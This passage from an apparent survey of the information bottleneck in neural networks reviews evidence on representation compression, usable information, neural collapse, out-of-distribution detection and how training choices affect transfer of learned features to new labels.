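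In the larger noisy networks that Goldfeld and colleagues trained, I(X;Z) fell during training only in some cases, but it always tracked how tightly inputs of the same class clustered. Clusters also formed in networks without noise, where the exact information cannot fall, and they showed that binned estimates measure this clustering. The compression phase seen in those estimates was therefore a real geometric change, but not a loss of information. They also found evidence that compression may not cause good generalisation.

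### The dispute since 2025

Shwartz-Ziv (2021) still defended the two-phase account in his doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, and added calculations for infinite ensembles of infinitely wide networks. The information can be computed for these ensembles, and compressing the input did help them generalise. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) also treats fitting followed by compression as the typical course of training. It compares the timing with that of grokking, in which a network begins to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) treats the ReLU results as a problem that a revised theory must address.

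*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) reviews the conflicting measurements of compression. Some researchers have found compression in ReLU networks when the input contains irrelevant information, and others have seen both the fitting and compression phases in a large image classifier. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of estimator.

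Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoided the problem by training networks whose hidden units output only 0 or 1. A layer of ten such units has at most 1,024 states, so I(X;Z) is the entropy of the state, and 10,000 test images are enough to estimate it. With many more units, nearly every image produces its own state, and the estimate reflects only the number of images. They say some earlier studies of binary networks with 20-unit layers had this fault.

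In experiments with 375 networks trained on an artificial task and three image datasets, I(X;Z) ended at least 25% below its maximum in a large majority of cases. The maximum often came in the first epoch, when random weights produce random patterns, so part of the drop is the loss of this initial disorder. In one MNIST network, the last hidden layer ended with slightly more than log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, which suggests that it had almost collapsed to one pattern per digit. The network's accuracy was 96.8%, so by Fano's inequality the layer must hold at least 3.0 bits about the digit. At most a few tenths of a bit are therefore superfluous, and the layer is close to minimal sufficient even though the loss had no term penalizing I(X;Z).

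Compression was not a reliable sign of accuracy, however. Nothnagel and Geiger compared the final I(X;Z) with accuracy in 19 combinations of dataset, architecture and layer, across different strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). In 12, the networks that stored more about the input were significantly more accurate. In four they were significantly less accurate, and in three there was no clear relation. This can happen because I(X;Z) has a predictive part and a superfluous part, and it can fall when a network loses either one. A network that underfits loses the predictive part.

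The networks in this study are small, and the method covers only their narrowest layers, but the method gives the most trustworthy measurements of the quantity in the original claim. These measurements support part of that claim. Training often compresses the representation, occasionally almost to the minimum, but compression alone doesn't explain generalisation.

### Networks that discard nothing

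Invertible networks are the clearest case of good classification without compression. An invertible layer can split its input into two halves, a and b, and output the pair (a, b + g(a)), where g is any network. Subtracting g(a) from the second half of the output recovers b, so the layer loses no information. After any number of such layers, the input can still be computed exactly from the representation, so I(X;Z) is as large as possible.

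Dubois and colleagues cite the strong performance of these networks as evidence that generalisation does not require a small I(X;Z). Only the final step, in which a linear classifier reduces the representation to class scores, discards the information that the label doesn't need. The theorem on label blindness does not apply to the layers before that step, because they are sufficient but as far from minimal as possible. In principle, any label that the input determines can still be predicted exactly from these layers, though a simple classifier may be unable to do so.

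### Usable information

Mutual information assumes that whoever reads the representation can use any function, however complicated. To take account of the reader, Xu and colleagues introduced usable information in 2020, and Dubois and colleagues built a new bottleneck on it. Let V be a family of classifiers, such as all linear ones, where each classifier f assigns probabilities f(y|z) to the labels. The usable information is the drop in uncertainty that the best member of the family achieves:

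I_V(Z→Y) = H(Y) − min_{f∈V} E[−log₂ f(Y|Z)]

If V contains every possible classifier, this equals I(Z;Y). For smaller families it can only be lower, and it is zero when Z and Y are independent. It is also easier to estimate than I(Z;Y), because the second term is the test loss of the best classifier in the family.

A representation can contain information about a feature that a linear classifier cannot use. Let Z consist of two independent fair bits, A and B, and let the feature be their exclusive-or. Z determines the feature, so its mutual information with the feature is 1 bit. But a logistic regression computes a weighted sum of A and B, and neither bit by itself makes the feature more or less likely. Its best prediction is always probability 1/2, so the linearly usable information is 0 bits. If a later layer computes the exclusive-or and stores it as a separate number, the usable information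 rises to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays the same.

Processing can increase usable information, although by the data processing inequality it cannot increase mutual information. Spiridonov and colleagues cite an experiment by Alain and Bengio in which linear classifiers separated the classes better in deeper layers of image networks. The deeper layers had no more information about the class than the pixels, but they had it in a form that a linear classifier could use.

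A feature can also be hard to read because its scale is small. For example, a representation might store the shape in numbers around 1 and the colour in a separate number that varies by a millionth. A linear classifier with unlimited weights can read the colour perfectly by multiplying that number by a huge factor. If the weights are limited, or training stops before they have grown enough, the classifier can barely detect the colour.

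### Sufficiency and minimality for a family of classifiers

Dubois and colleagues call a representation V-sufficient if it maximises I_V(Z→Y), so that some classifier in V reaches the best loss possible with any representation. A classifier that outputs one of ten labels cannot predict a whole image, so they define minimality using new labels. They take the inputs that share a label, such as all photographs of cats, and assign them arbitrary new labels in every possible way. The usable information about these new labels, averaged over all labelings and classes, measures how well classifiers in V can tell inputs of the same class apart. A V-sufficient representation is V-minimal if this average is as low as possible.

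When the input determines the target, the lowest possible average is zero, and at that minimum no classifier in V can distinguish one cat from another. If V contains all classifiers, the definition reduces to ordinary minimal sufficiency. For linear classifiers and a deterministic encoder, it means that all inputs of a class have the same representation. If two cats had different representations, the cats could be split into two groups along some direction, and a linear classifier could predict a cat's group better than chance.

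Their main theorem says that if Z is V-minimal and V-sufficient, every classifier in V that minimises the loss on the training set also has the best achievable loss on new data. It assumes that:

- the input determines the label;
- there are finitely many possible inputs, representations and labels;
- the training set has at least one example of every class;
- the loss is the logarithmic one, and V satisfies some mild conditions that ordinary neural networks meet.

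The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a classifier fits all the training examples but makes mistakes on other cats. It then treats the training cats differently from some of the others, so a small change turns it into a classifier in V that partly predicts whether a cat was in the training set. But membership in the training set is one of the arbitrary labelings, and a V-minimal representation has no usable information about those.

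The theorem is about the classifier trained on top of a given encoder. To be V-minimal and V-sufficient, the encoder must already map every possible cat image, including images outside the training set, to a representation that every classifier in V treats the same way as those of other cats. All the difficulty of generalising therefore lies in learning the encoder from finitely many examples. The theorem gives a reason to want such a representation but doesn't guarantee that training will find one.

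### The Decodable Information Bottleneck

Dubois and colleagues approximate V-minimal representations by training a network with several classifiers on top. One predicts the true label. Three or four others are trained to predict arbitrary labels within each class, but the training signal they pass to the encoder has its sign reversed, so the encoder learns to make those labels impossible to predict. They call the combined loss the Decodable Information Bottleneck (DIB).

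Their first experiment supports the idea that whether a representation is sufficient depends on the classifier that uses it. They trained encoders jointly with classifiers of one width, froze them, and trained classifiers of another width on the frozen representations. For a task on CIFAR-100 images, results were best when the two widths matched and worst when the second classifier was much narrower than the first, because it couldn't separate the classes.

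Minimality was tested by searching for the classifier that fits the training data but does as badly as possible on the test data. The table gives the test loss of these worst-case classifiers, and the average test loss of ordinary ones, for encoders trained in different ways. Lower is better.

| Training of the encoder | Average test loss | Worst test loss |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 4.62 | 10.23 |
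| Weight decay | 4.96 | 10.25 |
| Dropout | 1.49 | 1.90 |
| Variational information bottleneck | 1.76 | 1.82 |
| DIB, for a larger family than the final classifier's | 1.74 | 1.94 |
| DIB, for a smaller family | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| DIB, for the same family | 1.38 | 1.41 |

In theory, minimality for a larger family should also work, since it implies minimality for the smaller one. Dubois and colleagues attribute its poorer result to the difficulty of estimating it from limited data, which is greatest for ordinary mutual information. The set-up favours their method, DIB, because they left out settings that usually help, such as large learning rates. In ordinary classification, DIB did slightly worse than dropout.

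They also measured V-minimality in 562 ordinary convolutional networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly. Networks whose representations gave less usable information about arbitrary labels tended to have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.47. The best other measure they recomputed reached 0.39, although an earlier study had reported 0.48 for it. Usable information thus tracks generalisation fairly consistently, unlike the number of stored bits in Nothnagel and Geiger's networks.

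### Reading out what the task did not require

One can test for minimality directly by training a network on one target, then training a second classifier, called a probe, to extract something else from its hidden layers. Dubois and colleagues trained a network to identify the objects in CIFAR-10 photographs overlaid with MNIST digits, then trained a probe to identify the digits. The probe did worse as the DIB penalty increased, because the penalty had removed usable information about the digits, even though nobody had specified them as a nuisance.

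Networks trained without a compression penalty can keep nearly all the information in their inputs. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, trained networks on small estimation problems for which they could calculate the exact posterior. In one, 100 noisy input units in two groups responded to the position of a single object, and the network had to estimate that position. The strength of each group's response was a nuisance variable that changed from trial to trial. After training, Kalburge and Lengyel fitted two probes to the hidden layer, one to recover the posterior and the other to reconstruct the 100 inputs.

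Two reference networks served as comparisons, one that copied its input into the hidden layer and one that stored only the posterior. The posterior could be recovered well from the trained networks, but the inputs were as easy to reconstruct as from the copying network. The trained networks' representations were therefore roughly sufficient but not compressed. This is less surprising given that the hidden layer had 200 units for 100 inputs, so the networks did not have to discard anything.

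A smaller hidden layer did not produce a minimal representation either, because limited capacity forces a network to lose information, but not necessarily the irrelevant part. Kalburge and Lengyel trained recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time, to track a moving quantity over 40 noisy measurements with only 13 hidden units. These networks lost some information about older measurements, but much less than an optimal tracker would, and they held less information about the posterior than either reference network. Networks with five hidden units showed the same pattern.

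Training doesn't always make relevant information easier to read. In a task that required adding two positions, a linear probe extracted less information about the posterior than a nonlinear probe, and training did not narrow the gap. Kalburge and Lengyel also distinguish irreversible loss from a weaker kind of compression, in which a layer keeps irrelevant information in directions that the next linear step ignores. A probe can still read this information from the layer, but it doesn't affect the network's output.

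Untrained networks are an essential comparison because random weights also pass on or lose information. Spiridonov and colleagues made this comparison in nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. For each layer, they fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct small patches of the layer's input from its output, and recorded the fraction of the variance it recovered. In seven of the networks, among layers whose filters cover more than one position, the decoder recovered nearly all of the variance at the first layer but only 10% to 40% at the last.

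Much of the loss comes from the architecture. Less information could be recovered from a layer when its inputs varied in more directions than it had output channels, while almost everything could be recovered from layers with enough channels, at any depth. Trained weights preserved more information than random ones in some architectures and less in others. When Spiridonov and colleagues gave random weights the directions that the trained weights respond to, recovery rose in 11 of 13 models. Copying how strongly the trained weights respond along each direction, or how often the units are active, tended to lower it. Training can therefore raise or lower recovery, and a drop in recoverable information with depth is not by itself evidence that a network has learned to discard nuisances.

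The measure is the amount of variance in each layer's own input that a decoder can recover. It does not measure information in bits or how much of the original image remains. In networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input around it, later layers may also receive what that layer has lost.

### Neural collapse

Neural collapse is an extreme form of clustering. When training continues long after a network classifies every training example correctly, the last hidden layer's outputs for each class tend to converge to a single point, and the points for different classes spread out evenly around their common centre. With ten equally common classes, a fully collapsed layer takes ten values on the training set and stores 3.32 bits, all of them about the label. A fully collapsed layer is therefore a minimal sufficient representation on the training set. V-minimality for linear classifiers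 also requires exactly this collapse when the encoder is deterministic.

If, before the limit, the examples of a class lie within a millionth of one another but never coincide, a probe with limited weights can hardly distinguish them, yet I(X;Z) still equals the entropy of the whole training set. The distance shrinks gradually during training, but the number of bits would drop only at the limit, which finite training need not reach.

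Collapse is also minimal only for the recorded labels. Suppose a photograph could equally show a wolf or a husky, and the dataset labels it "wolf". A fully collapsed layer maps it to the same point as the clearest wolves and loses the ambiguity. A minimal sufficient representation for the noisy label would keep that ambiguity.

An encoder that has learned to bring the training images of each class together at one point may not do the same for new images, which can land between the points or at the wrong one. Nothnagel and Geiger's MNIST network came close to ten patterns on test images too, but MNIST is easy. Their CIFAR-10 network reached only 53.3% accuracy. If its test images had fallen onto ten points, nearly half would have been at the point of another class, and the layer would have been compressed without being sufficient.

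Earlier layers also collapse examples of the same class less. Goldfeld and colleagues found that these examples cluster more tightly from one layer to the next, so a middle layer still distinguishes examples that the last layer represents almost identically. This may be why, in the network that Gidaris and colleagues trained to predict image rotation, classifiers recognised objects much better using features from the second block than from the fifth. However, Gidaris and colleagues did not measure clustering, and the later blocks may still contain the objects' identity in a form that their classifiers could not use.

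## Experiments on transfer to other labels

A minimal sufficient representation T* holds I(T*;Y′) bits about a later label Y′, but a trained network may hold more or less, so researchers have to measure how much it holds. Some test whether a detector can detect classes that were absent from training. Others freeze a trained network, fit a small classifier for new labels, and record the classifier's accuracy.

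### Flagging classes that training never included

An out-of-distribution detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and rejects inputs with high scores. The usual benchmarks draw the unfamiliar inputs from another dataset, such as CIFAR-10 photographs for a detector trained on MNIST digits. Yang and colleagues point out that any visible difference between the datasets is then enough to tell them apart, even if it is unrelated to the labels.

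In their adjacent out-of-distribution test, all the images come from one dataset. They remove a random quarter of its classes from the training data, then test whether the detector flags new images of those classes. They repeat this three times with different classes. The same problem arises in medical imaging when a new disease appears, because its scans look much like those in the training data.

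The experiments use two measures. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a random familiar one. Useless scores give 50%. FPR95 is the percentage of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the familiar ones. Lower is better, and useless scores give 95%.

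Label blindness predicts exactly these chance values when the surrogate target depends only on one part of the input, X₁, and the labels only on an independent part, X₂. Holding out classes then means keeping only the inputs whose X₂ lies in some set A. Yang and colleagues' filtering lemma, the result behind the earlier example of training only on red and yellow shapes, has a one-line proof for a fixed set A:

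P(X₁=a | X₂∈A) = P(X₁=a) P(X₂∈A) / P(X₂∈A) = P(X₁=a)

Suppose the surrogate target depends only on whose face a photograph shows, and people's identities are independent of their expressions. Removing the angry faces leaves the same mix of people, so the surrogate task doesn't change and nothing in training shows that an expression is missing. A minimal sufficient representation then has the same distribution for angry faces as for other faces, and so does any score computed from it.

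Yang and colleagues ran the test on photographs of faces showing seven expressions, 196 models of car, 101 kinds of food, and the two CIFAR datasets. Their supervised detector is a network trained on the labels of the remaining classes, and it flags an image as unfamiliar when its highest class probability is low. Other detectors are trained on SimCLR's matching task or on a rotation task, and score an image by its distance to nearby training images in the representation. The diffusion detector masks part of an image, fills it in and measures the difference from the original. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

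| Detector | Faces | Cars | Food | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, highest class probability | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 | 85.3 | 78.3 |
| SimCLR, nearest neighbours | 52.0 | 52.5 | 61.1 | 77.6 | 68.8 |
| Rotation, nearest neighbours | 46.1 | 51.1 | 49.7 | 71.4 | 48.1 |
| Diffusion, perceptual distance | 54.7 | 53.8 | 52.9 | – | – |
| CLIPN, "agree to differ" score | 44.2 | 81.1 | 84.9 | – | – |
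| CLIPN, highest class probability | 58.7 | 76.5 | 80.5 | – | – |

On faces and cars, the three detectors trained without labels performed close to chance. SimCLR's FPR95 on faces was 95.0%, which is what guessing would give. Labels helped, but the supervised detector still accepted 88.2% of the faces with held-out expressions. When the unfamiliar images were CIFAR-10 photographs instead of other faces, SimCLR's AUROC was 99.7%, which supports the complaint about the usual benchmarks.

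SimCLR did much better on CIFAR, within 8 to 10 points of the supervised detector. Yang and colleagues suggest that SimCLR learns the relevant features there and that the classes, such as airplanes and dogs, look less alike. Rotation is independent of the class in both CIFAR datasets, yet the detector trained to predict rotation had an AUROC of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 and 48.1% on CIFAR-100. If the rotation is always clear from the image, a minimal sufficient representation would give 50% on both. The CIFAR-10 network therefore kept information about the class that predicting rotation did not require.

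CLIPN needs no training on the dataset. It adapts a model that learned to match images with captions, so the captions act as its surrogate target. Those captions often name the make and model of a car, or a dish such as Caesar salad. Captions containing the word "angry" often accompany pictures without a face, such as a picture of a fist. CLIPN did well on cars and food and badly on faces, as one would expect if it keeps what its captions describe.

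However, its AUROC on faces also varied between 44.2% and 58.7% depending on how the same model's outputs were turned into a score. An AUROC near chance is therefore weak evidence that the representation lacks the information. For example, a detector might score images by their distance from the centre of the training data. If the held-out expression forms a tight cluster of its own at the same distance as the others, the detector's AUROC is about 50%, although a linear classifier could pick out the expression perfectly.

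Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tried to separate these two causes in four networks trained on ImageNet labels. They fitted a linear classifier to the features of familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector cannot do because it has no examples of unfamiliar images. The classifier still made errors on the hard datasets, so some of the information was either missing from the features or in a form a linear classifier could not use.

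The features contained much of the remaining information, but the Mahalanobis score did not use it. This score measures the distance from an image's features to the nearest class average, relative to the usual spread in each direction. When Li and colleagues restricted it to the directions most useful for a given unfamiliar dataset, AUROC rose by over 10 points on average. For the two transformer networks, this closed nearly all of the gap to the linear classifier. But the directions chosen for one dataset made detection worse on others, so nobody could choose them in advance.

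They also trained a small network on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and tested whether it could detect dogs as a new class. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 53.7%, and the features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, since the network's training never required separating them. Information missing from the representation is a plausible explanation for both this result and the one on faces. For the faces, training a classifier on SimCLR's representation to predict all seven expressions would test this explanation more directly than a detector's score does.

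### Training data from a single domain

*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) reports that labels do not remove the problem. All three researchers who ran the adjacent test also worked on this paper. It studies networks trained on a single domain, such as microscope images of colon tissue. Detectors built on such a network should easily reject a handwritten digit, but they often fail to.

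Their theorem splits the input into class features and independent domain features. If the class features determine the label and all training data come from one domain, a minimal sufficient representation Z has zero mutual information with the domain features. The proof follows the one for strict label blindness.

The theorem is about the training data, where the domain is constant. A constant has zero entropy, so it has zero mutual information with every representation, even an exact copy of the pixels, which is enough to tell colon tissue from digits. This objection doesn't apply to features that vary within the domain, such as the strength of a tissue stain, but for them the theorem only restates label blindness.

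Minimality on the training data also does not determine what an encoder outputs for unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the training data contain only red objects and the target is their shape. One encoder outputs the shape of any object. Another outputs the shape of red objects and a special symbol for everything else. Both give the same outputs on the training data and are minimal sufficient there, but only the second encoder's output shows that a blue object is unfamiliar.

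The experiments are more informative than the theorem. Yang and colleagues used 11 single-domain datasets, including satellite images, kidney tissue, diseased leaves, playing cards and yoga poses. In each, they held out a third of the classes as unfamiliar inputs from the same domain and trained each network on the rest, using five different choices of held-out classes. Eight further datasets supplied inputs from other domains.

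Their remedy, domain filtering, adds a frozen copy of DINOv2, a vision model pretrained without labels on a wide range of images. The filter measures an input's distance from the nearest training images in DINOv2's representation. If that distance is greater than it is for 99% of the training images, the filter rejects the input. Otherwise, it passes the input to an ordinary detector that uses the trained network's features. The table gives FPR95 in per cent for a ResNet-50 that started from ImageNet weights, averaged over every dataset except the one of rocks.

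| Detector | Held-out classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 61.8 | 38.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 64.4 | 25.8 |
| Mahalanobis score | 59.9 | 16.2 |
| Frozen DINOv2 alone, nearest neighbours | 79.7 | 0.9 |
| Filter, then nearest neighbours | 64.3 | 2.5 |
| Filter, then Mahalanobis score | 60.0 | 11.8 |

With nearest neighbours, the filter cut the errors on other domains from 25.8% to 2.5% and left the errors on held-out classes almost unchanged. Yang and colleagues regard this as strong evidence for their theory. The result shows that the frozen model holds information about the domain in a form that a nearest-neighbour score can use, but not that the fine-tuned network has lost that information.

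The experiments did not measure the mutual information, and a detector can do badly even when it is high, since Fano's inequality gives only a lower bound on the error. The same fine-tuned features gave an FPR95 of 38.9% with class probabilities and 16.2% with the Mahalanobis score. On kidney tissue the figures were 76.6% and 3.8%, so most of the information about the domain was in the features, but the class probabilities did not use it. On food photographs, a detector using the Mahalanobis score still accepted 52.1% of the images from other domains, so some information may be missing from the features.

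The clearest sign that training on narrow labels changes the representation comes from DINOv2. Before fine-tuning, its nearest-neighbour FPR95 was 0.9% on other domains and 79.7% on held-out classes. After fine-tuning on the single-domain labels, the figures were 25.4% and 61.9%. With the same architecture and the same kind of score, fine-tuning made held-out classes easier to detect and other domains harder to detect. All these results are consistent with a loss of usable information. They do not require a complete loss of mutual information, and the Mahalanobis results suggest that a complete loss did not occur on most datasets.

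The filter does not alter the trained network, so the network's accuracy on its own labels stays the same. However, it requires running a second network and rejects about 1% of legitimate inputs. The filter also needs a domain that is narrow in practice. The rock dataset ranges from close-ups of minerals to what seems to be a marble countertop, and these outliers loosened the rejection threshold so much that FPR95 was still 52.5% with the filter. Setting the threshold to accept 98% of the training images instead of 99% reduced FPR95 to 27.9%, but rejected about twice as many legitimate inputs.

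### Better training losses, worse transfer

Transfer tests measure whether a network's frozen features can predict new labels, whereas detection tests measure only whether the network can detect that a label is new. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with nine different losses, eight times each. They then fitted linear classifiers to the frozen last hidden layer for eight other datasets.

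They also measured class separation, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average distance between images of the same class to the average distance between all images. It is 0 when images of the same class are on average as far apart as images in general, and 1 when each class occupies a single point. The table shows accuracies in per cent for some of the losses. Softmax is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and cosine softmax compares only the directions of the features and the class weights. Its temperature controls how strongly the loss separates the classes.

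| Training loss | ImageNet | Class separation | Pets | CIFAR-100 | Food | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.0 | 0.349 | 92.0 | 76.9 | 74.6 | 60.3 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 92.9 | 75.2 | 72.7 | 54.8 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 62.0 | 36.7 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 84.7 | 56.3 | 39.8 | 15.3 |
| Cosine softmax, lowest temperature | 74.9 | 0.236 | 91.7 | 76.5 | 73.4 | 62.9 |

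All the alternative losses except squared error gave significantly better accuracy on ImageNet than softmax, but softmax gave the best features for most of the other datasets. Across the losses, greater class separation went with lower average transfer accuracy (rank correlation −0.93). But features with greater separation gave better results when Kornblith and colleagues used 40,000 images to fit a new classifier for the ImageNet classes, so the features had become specialised for those classes rather than for the training photographs.

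The results on the pets dataset closely match the theory of later labels. Of its 37 breeds, 25 are also ImageNet classes, and mapping an ImageNet classifier's top prediction to a breed gives 71.2% accuracy. I(Y;Y′) is therefore high for pets, and even a representation that held only the ImageNet class would do fairly well. Most of the losses barely changed accuracy on pets. The cars dataset distinguishes 196 models by make and year, far more finely than ImageNet does, and accuracy on it fell from 60.3% to 15.3%.

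These results are consistent with a loss of usable information near the output. Networks trained with different losses had similar representations except in about the last third of their layers. When Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned every layer on the new labels, the differences in accuracy nearly disappeared, and even the squared-error network reached 91.4% on cars. Fine-tuning retrains the last layers, so it cannot show whether their frozen features still contained information about car models. Nearest-neighbour classifiers also did worse on the frozen features, but neither they nor linear classifiers can show that information is absent. Squeezing each class into a small region would make the information hard to use even if it were still present.

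Lowering the temperature of cosine softmax reverses the effect but also lowers accuracy on ImageNet. At the lowest temperature, ImageNet accuracy was 2.7 points below its best and 2.1 points below ordinary softmax, while accuracy on cars was 2.6 points above softmax. As the temperature rose from 0.04 to 0.08, the squeezing did not improve ImageNet accuracy, which stayed at about 77.6%, while accuracy on cars fell from 45.1% to 25.7%. Better prediction of the target therefore does not explain why those networks discarded so much.

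*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) compares the layers of a single network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers that clustered each class more tightly tended to do worse on transfer (a correlation of −0.60) and better at detecting unfamiliar images (0.77). The detection result seems to contradict domain feature collapse, in which compression makes detection worse, but tight clusters in the training data don't determine where unfamiliar images land, as with the two encoders for red shapes. If they land between the clusters, compression makes them easier to spot.

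Harun and colleagues conclude that one set of features cannot serve both transfer and detection. They add a loss term that pushes each encoder representation away from its nearest neighbour, and they attach extra layers designed to collapse each class toward a single point. They use the encoder for transfer and the collapsed layers for detection and the original classification. SimCLR has a similar split, in which the head that is discarded after training becomes invariant and the encoder keeps more information.

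### Training for longer

The length of training also matters. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Discriminability-Transferability Trade-Off*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 for 190 epochs. After each epoch they froze it and fitted new classifiers for two other image datasets. The network kept getting better at grouping CIFAR-100 images by class, but accuracy on the other datasets peaked midway through training and then fell. The same happened with three other architectures and on six target datasets, while the test loss on CIFAR-100 showed no sign of overfitting.

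Cui and colleagues attribute the fall to over-compression, the discarding of input information needed for the other datasets. To test this, they estimated mutual information by training a second network to tell matched pairs of image and representation from mismatched ones. The estimates of I(X;Z) and of the information about the new labels both declined late in training.

As in the other networks without randomness, the exact I(X;Z) almost certainly did not decline, because it stays at log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits as long as no two of the 50,000 training images share a representation. Cui and colleagues' estimator measures how well a network of limited size can match images to representations after 10,000 training steps, so a falling estimate is better evidence that information became harder to use than that it was lost. This would also be enough to explain the fall in transfer accuracy, because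 the new classifiers were limited too.

Their explanation, that tighter classes make transfer worse, fits poorly with one observation by Kornblith and colleagues, who found that with ordinary softmax on ImageNet, class separation peaks early in training and then falls. If tighter classes were the only cause of poor transfer, transfer should improve late in training. The two studies used different datasets and measures, so the pattern on CIFAR-100 may not be universal.

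Cui and colleagues' remedy adds a contrastive loss in two stages. In the first stage, the network learns the labels and learns to recognise each training image among the others. They save this network, and in the second stage they keep training while requiring each image's representation to match the one the saved network produces. In bottleneck terms, recognising individual images is a second target, and a representation sufficient for it has to keep much more than the class.

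The remedy raised accuracy on the original labels from 79.3% to 80.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 76.1% to 76.4% for a larger network on ImageNet. Giving more weight to recognising individual images greatly improved transfer from CIFAR-100, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 itself was 79.4%, no worse than with ordinary training. Transfer from ImageNet improved modestly. With frozen features, accuracy rose from 62.5% to 63.7% on bird species and from 27.8% to 28.2% on aircraft.

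Stronger image alterations during ordinary training helped more, reaching 64.8% and 31.2% on those two datasets and 76.8% on ImageNet. Cui and colleagues suppose that the alterations make compression harder, but stronger alterations also give the network more varied training data, and the experiments do not separate these two effects. Either way, a network need not lose accuracy on its target to keep more information for later use.

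### Coarse labels first, fine labels later

The fall in accuracy on cars is an extreme case of a common situation, in which the later labels subdivide the classes used in training. *Twofold Debiasing Enhances Fine-Grained Learning with Coarse Labels* (2025) describes the standard test, in which an encoder is trained only on broad categories and a classifier is then fitted to its frozen features using a few labelled examples of each subclass. If the representation is fully minimal, these examples cannot help the classifier distinguish subclasses of the same category. This is why such a representation, trained on the groups of CIFAR-100, cannot give more than 20% accuracy on the individual classes, since each group contains five.

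*The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) shows what changes when one trains on the fine labels instead. The predicted probability of a coarse class is the sum over its fine classes, and the loss then splits into two parts:

L_fine = L_coarse + L_intra-class

Suppose a photograph shows a bear, and the network gives "bear" a probability of 0.5 and its group, large carnivores, a total of 0.9. The fine loss is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. Of this, log₂(1/0.9) = 0.15 bits is the coarse loss, and log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits is the loss for confusing the bear with other large carnivores. Training on the groups alone does not push the network to reduce the 0.85 bits.

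A representation that is sufficient for the fine classes is also sufficient for the groups, since each class belongs to one group. In the exact theory, training on fine labels therefore loses no information about the coarse target, though for CIFAR-100 the representation stores 2.32 extra bits. In a real network, fine labels can improve coarse classification. According to *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, this happens when the best boundaries for the fine task largely coincide with the best ones for the coarse task, because the extra term in the loss then adds little difficulty. If the boundaries differ, the two parts of the loss may compete. The main burden of using fine labels is the extra work for the people who label the photographs by species instead of by group.

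Without fine labels, one can try to stop a network from giving all images of a class nearly the same features. *A Broad Study on the Transferability of Visual Representations* (Islam, 2021) concluded that features need enough variation within each class to transfer well. It found that training on labels leaves mostly high-level meaning in the last layers, while contrastive training keeps more low-level and mid-level information.

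Later work suggests that more variation within each class does not always improve transfer. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) changed this variation by adjusting the weight that combines two training losses. Transfer to object detection was best at a weight of 0.2. Average accuracy on five datasets, including aircraft, birds and flowers, was best at 0.5 when there were one or five labelled examples per class. Both weights gave moderate variation. Information alone would not explain why moderate variation worked best, because extra information never lowers the best possible accuracy. With only a few examples, however, a classifier can mistake irrelevant variation for a difference between classes.

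*Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) makes the same point about direction instead of amount, arguing that few-shot transfer requires the images of a class to cluster only along the directions that matter for the decision. Suppose a representation of dog images encodes breed along one direction and pose along another at right angles to it. A breed classifier needs each breed to occupy a narrow range along the breed direction, but the images can stay spread out along the pose direction, so a later classifier can still distinguish poses.
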